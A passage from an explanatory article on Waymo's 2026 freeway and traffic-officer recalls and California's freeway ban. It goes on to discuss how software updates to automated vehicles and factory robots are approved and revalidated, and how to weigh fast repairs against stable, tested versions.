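| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
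| Around 17 November | Waymo announces a pause in freeway driving in all its markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

The May pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026). In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, one passenger said that during a ride that month he saw construction signs and police lights ahead, and the car sped up.

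In June, Waymo described its remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. It gave more detail in an amended report submitted on 2 July. The cars now recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed down when they might be in one. Waymo had also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff help more. According to the amended report, cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, a month before Holt reported it in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

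Waymo returned to service 37 days after the pause. Supervised cars would have had to pass about 81 real closures a day to reach 3,000 in that time, even if the final software had been ready on the first day. Waymo therefore probably relied heavily on simulation.

SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates the incidents that led to the ban to 5 and 6 November. On 6 November, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around the police, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November, before three more on 9 November, and reported no collisions or injuries. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, but that rate excludes incidents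 without a collision.

California's motor vehicle department said that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action, but did not explain why that action did not prevent them. In June, Waymo had said the cause was that the cars gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. In November, the company referred only to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

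Waymo may have tested the repair on closures too similar to those in April and May. The incident with the police fits this explanation, because a line of patrol cars slowing traffic has no cones and appears on no map. Alternatively, something may have changed in the autumn. CBS News reports that Waymo expanded freeway service to Austin in September, and it may also have released new software. Knowing how many closures the cars passed each month, and which software version each car was running, would help to distinguish these explanations. If incidents per closure were already high in July, the repair was probably inadequate from the start, but if they rose only in October, a later change is more likely.

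The second November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. In one crash, a car stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind other traffic, and then drove into another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, six months later. A regression test should hide the officer for several seconds, because the old software would have passed a test with the officer in full view.

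Waymo called the two recalls "standard steps" in its safety approach, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on the closed-lane remedy and had not resumed freeway service. California will require evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo is still testing on freeways to collect examples of real closures, with specialists behind the wheel who can take over.

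### When a new version needs new approval

American manufacturers can install an update without asking NHTSA first. In the school-bus case, Waymo finished the update more than three weeks before it submitted the recall report. Repairs reach the road quickly this way, but nobody outside the company has to check them beforehand.

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, manufacturers need a software update management system. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For every update, the manufacturer must record which systems it affects and whether it changes anything covered by the vehicle's approval. A new colour scheme on the passenger screen, for example, wouldn't need a new approval. If an update changes an approved function in a way that affects the approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval from the authority, and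 the software gets a new identification number. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

These rules are harder to apply to a retrained network. Its description may stay the same even if the vehicle now brakes later for cyclists at dusk. The manufacturer and the authority should therefore agree in advance on performance limits as well as functions. A version that falls outside any of those limits would go back to the authority even if its purpose hasn't changed.

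The UN rules for automated driving exclude systems that modify themselves in use. If 4,000 cars each learned from their own trips, they would soon be running 4,000 different versions that the authority had not approved. A manufacturer may still collect recordings from the fleet, retrain one network centrally and test it before release. By contrast, the EU's Machinery Regulation allows self-evolving behaviour in safety functions if a notified body has assessed it.

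Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected part. A change, including one made only in software, is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures.

A factory that replaces the model controlling its casting arm has probably made a substantial modification if the arm now swings over a walkway and needs a new light curtain connected to the safety controls. An update that the manufacturer planned does not count as a substantial modification, which gives manufacturers a reason to describe planned updates as broadly as possible. A reviewer should therefore check that the original risk assessment covered the speeds, loads and movements the new model uses.

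### Revalidating a robot cell

How much of the casting cell's acceptance testing the factory has to repeat depends on what the updated model does.

| What the updated model does | What the engineer repeats |
|---|---|
| Chooses how to grip castings, within unchanged speed and space limits | Checks the safety settings' checksum and runs 300 new handovers |
| Slows the arm early, while a light curtain still provides the stop | The same, plus a test that the light curtain stops the arm whatever the model commands |
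| Detects people and triggers the protective stop | The detection tests, the stopping-time measurement and the calculation of the required gap; a notified body may also have to assess the change |

An update that helps a person detector miss fewer people can still create a hazard if it slows the detector down. If the new model takes 0.05 seconds longer per decision, the safety gap in the earlier example becomes 13 centimetres too short.

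A robotaxi company can test a release once for thousands of similar cars, but a robot manufacturer's customers have different layouts, lighting and workpieces. A test of 300 handovers at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours. Repeating it at 40 sites for every monthly update would take 1,200 hours a year. The manufacturer can do the general tests centrally, but each site still has to check whatever depends on its own layout. Factories should therefore be able to refuse an automatic update and keep the tested version until they have time to check the new one.

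### Fast repairs or stable versions

Suppose a fault makes a fleet pass four school buses illegally each week, and a full test of the repair takes four weeks. Waiting for the test allows 16 more illegal passes. If the company instead releases the repair at once, suppose there is a one in ten chance that it introduces a new fault, which causes 40 dangerous events a week for three weeks. That averages 12 dangerous events, so the choice between speed and testing is close. Keeping the cars away from school buses during the test would avoid most of the harm from either choice. Austin's school district had asked Waymo for something similar, and NHTSA asked the company whether it had stopped driving at the requested times.

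Frequent releases also leave little evidence about each version. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and changes its software every six weeks collects 24 million miles per version. That is enough to notice a large rise in serious injuries, but the fleet would have to run one version for about 69 weeks to reach the 275 million miles needed to assess the risk of deaths. Freezing the software for that long would be a mistake if engineers already knew how to prevent crashes.

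A better compromise is to keep a thoroughly tested base version for several months and release only small repairs to it. Engineers can then focus their tests on what a repair could affect, although a retrained network still needs the full regression suite. Waymo's school-bus hotfix contained other changes to how the cars behaved around stopped school buses. Those changes may have been useful, but they make it harder to tell which change helped and which, if any, contributed to the later incidents.
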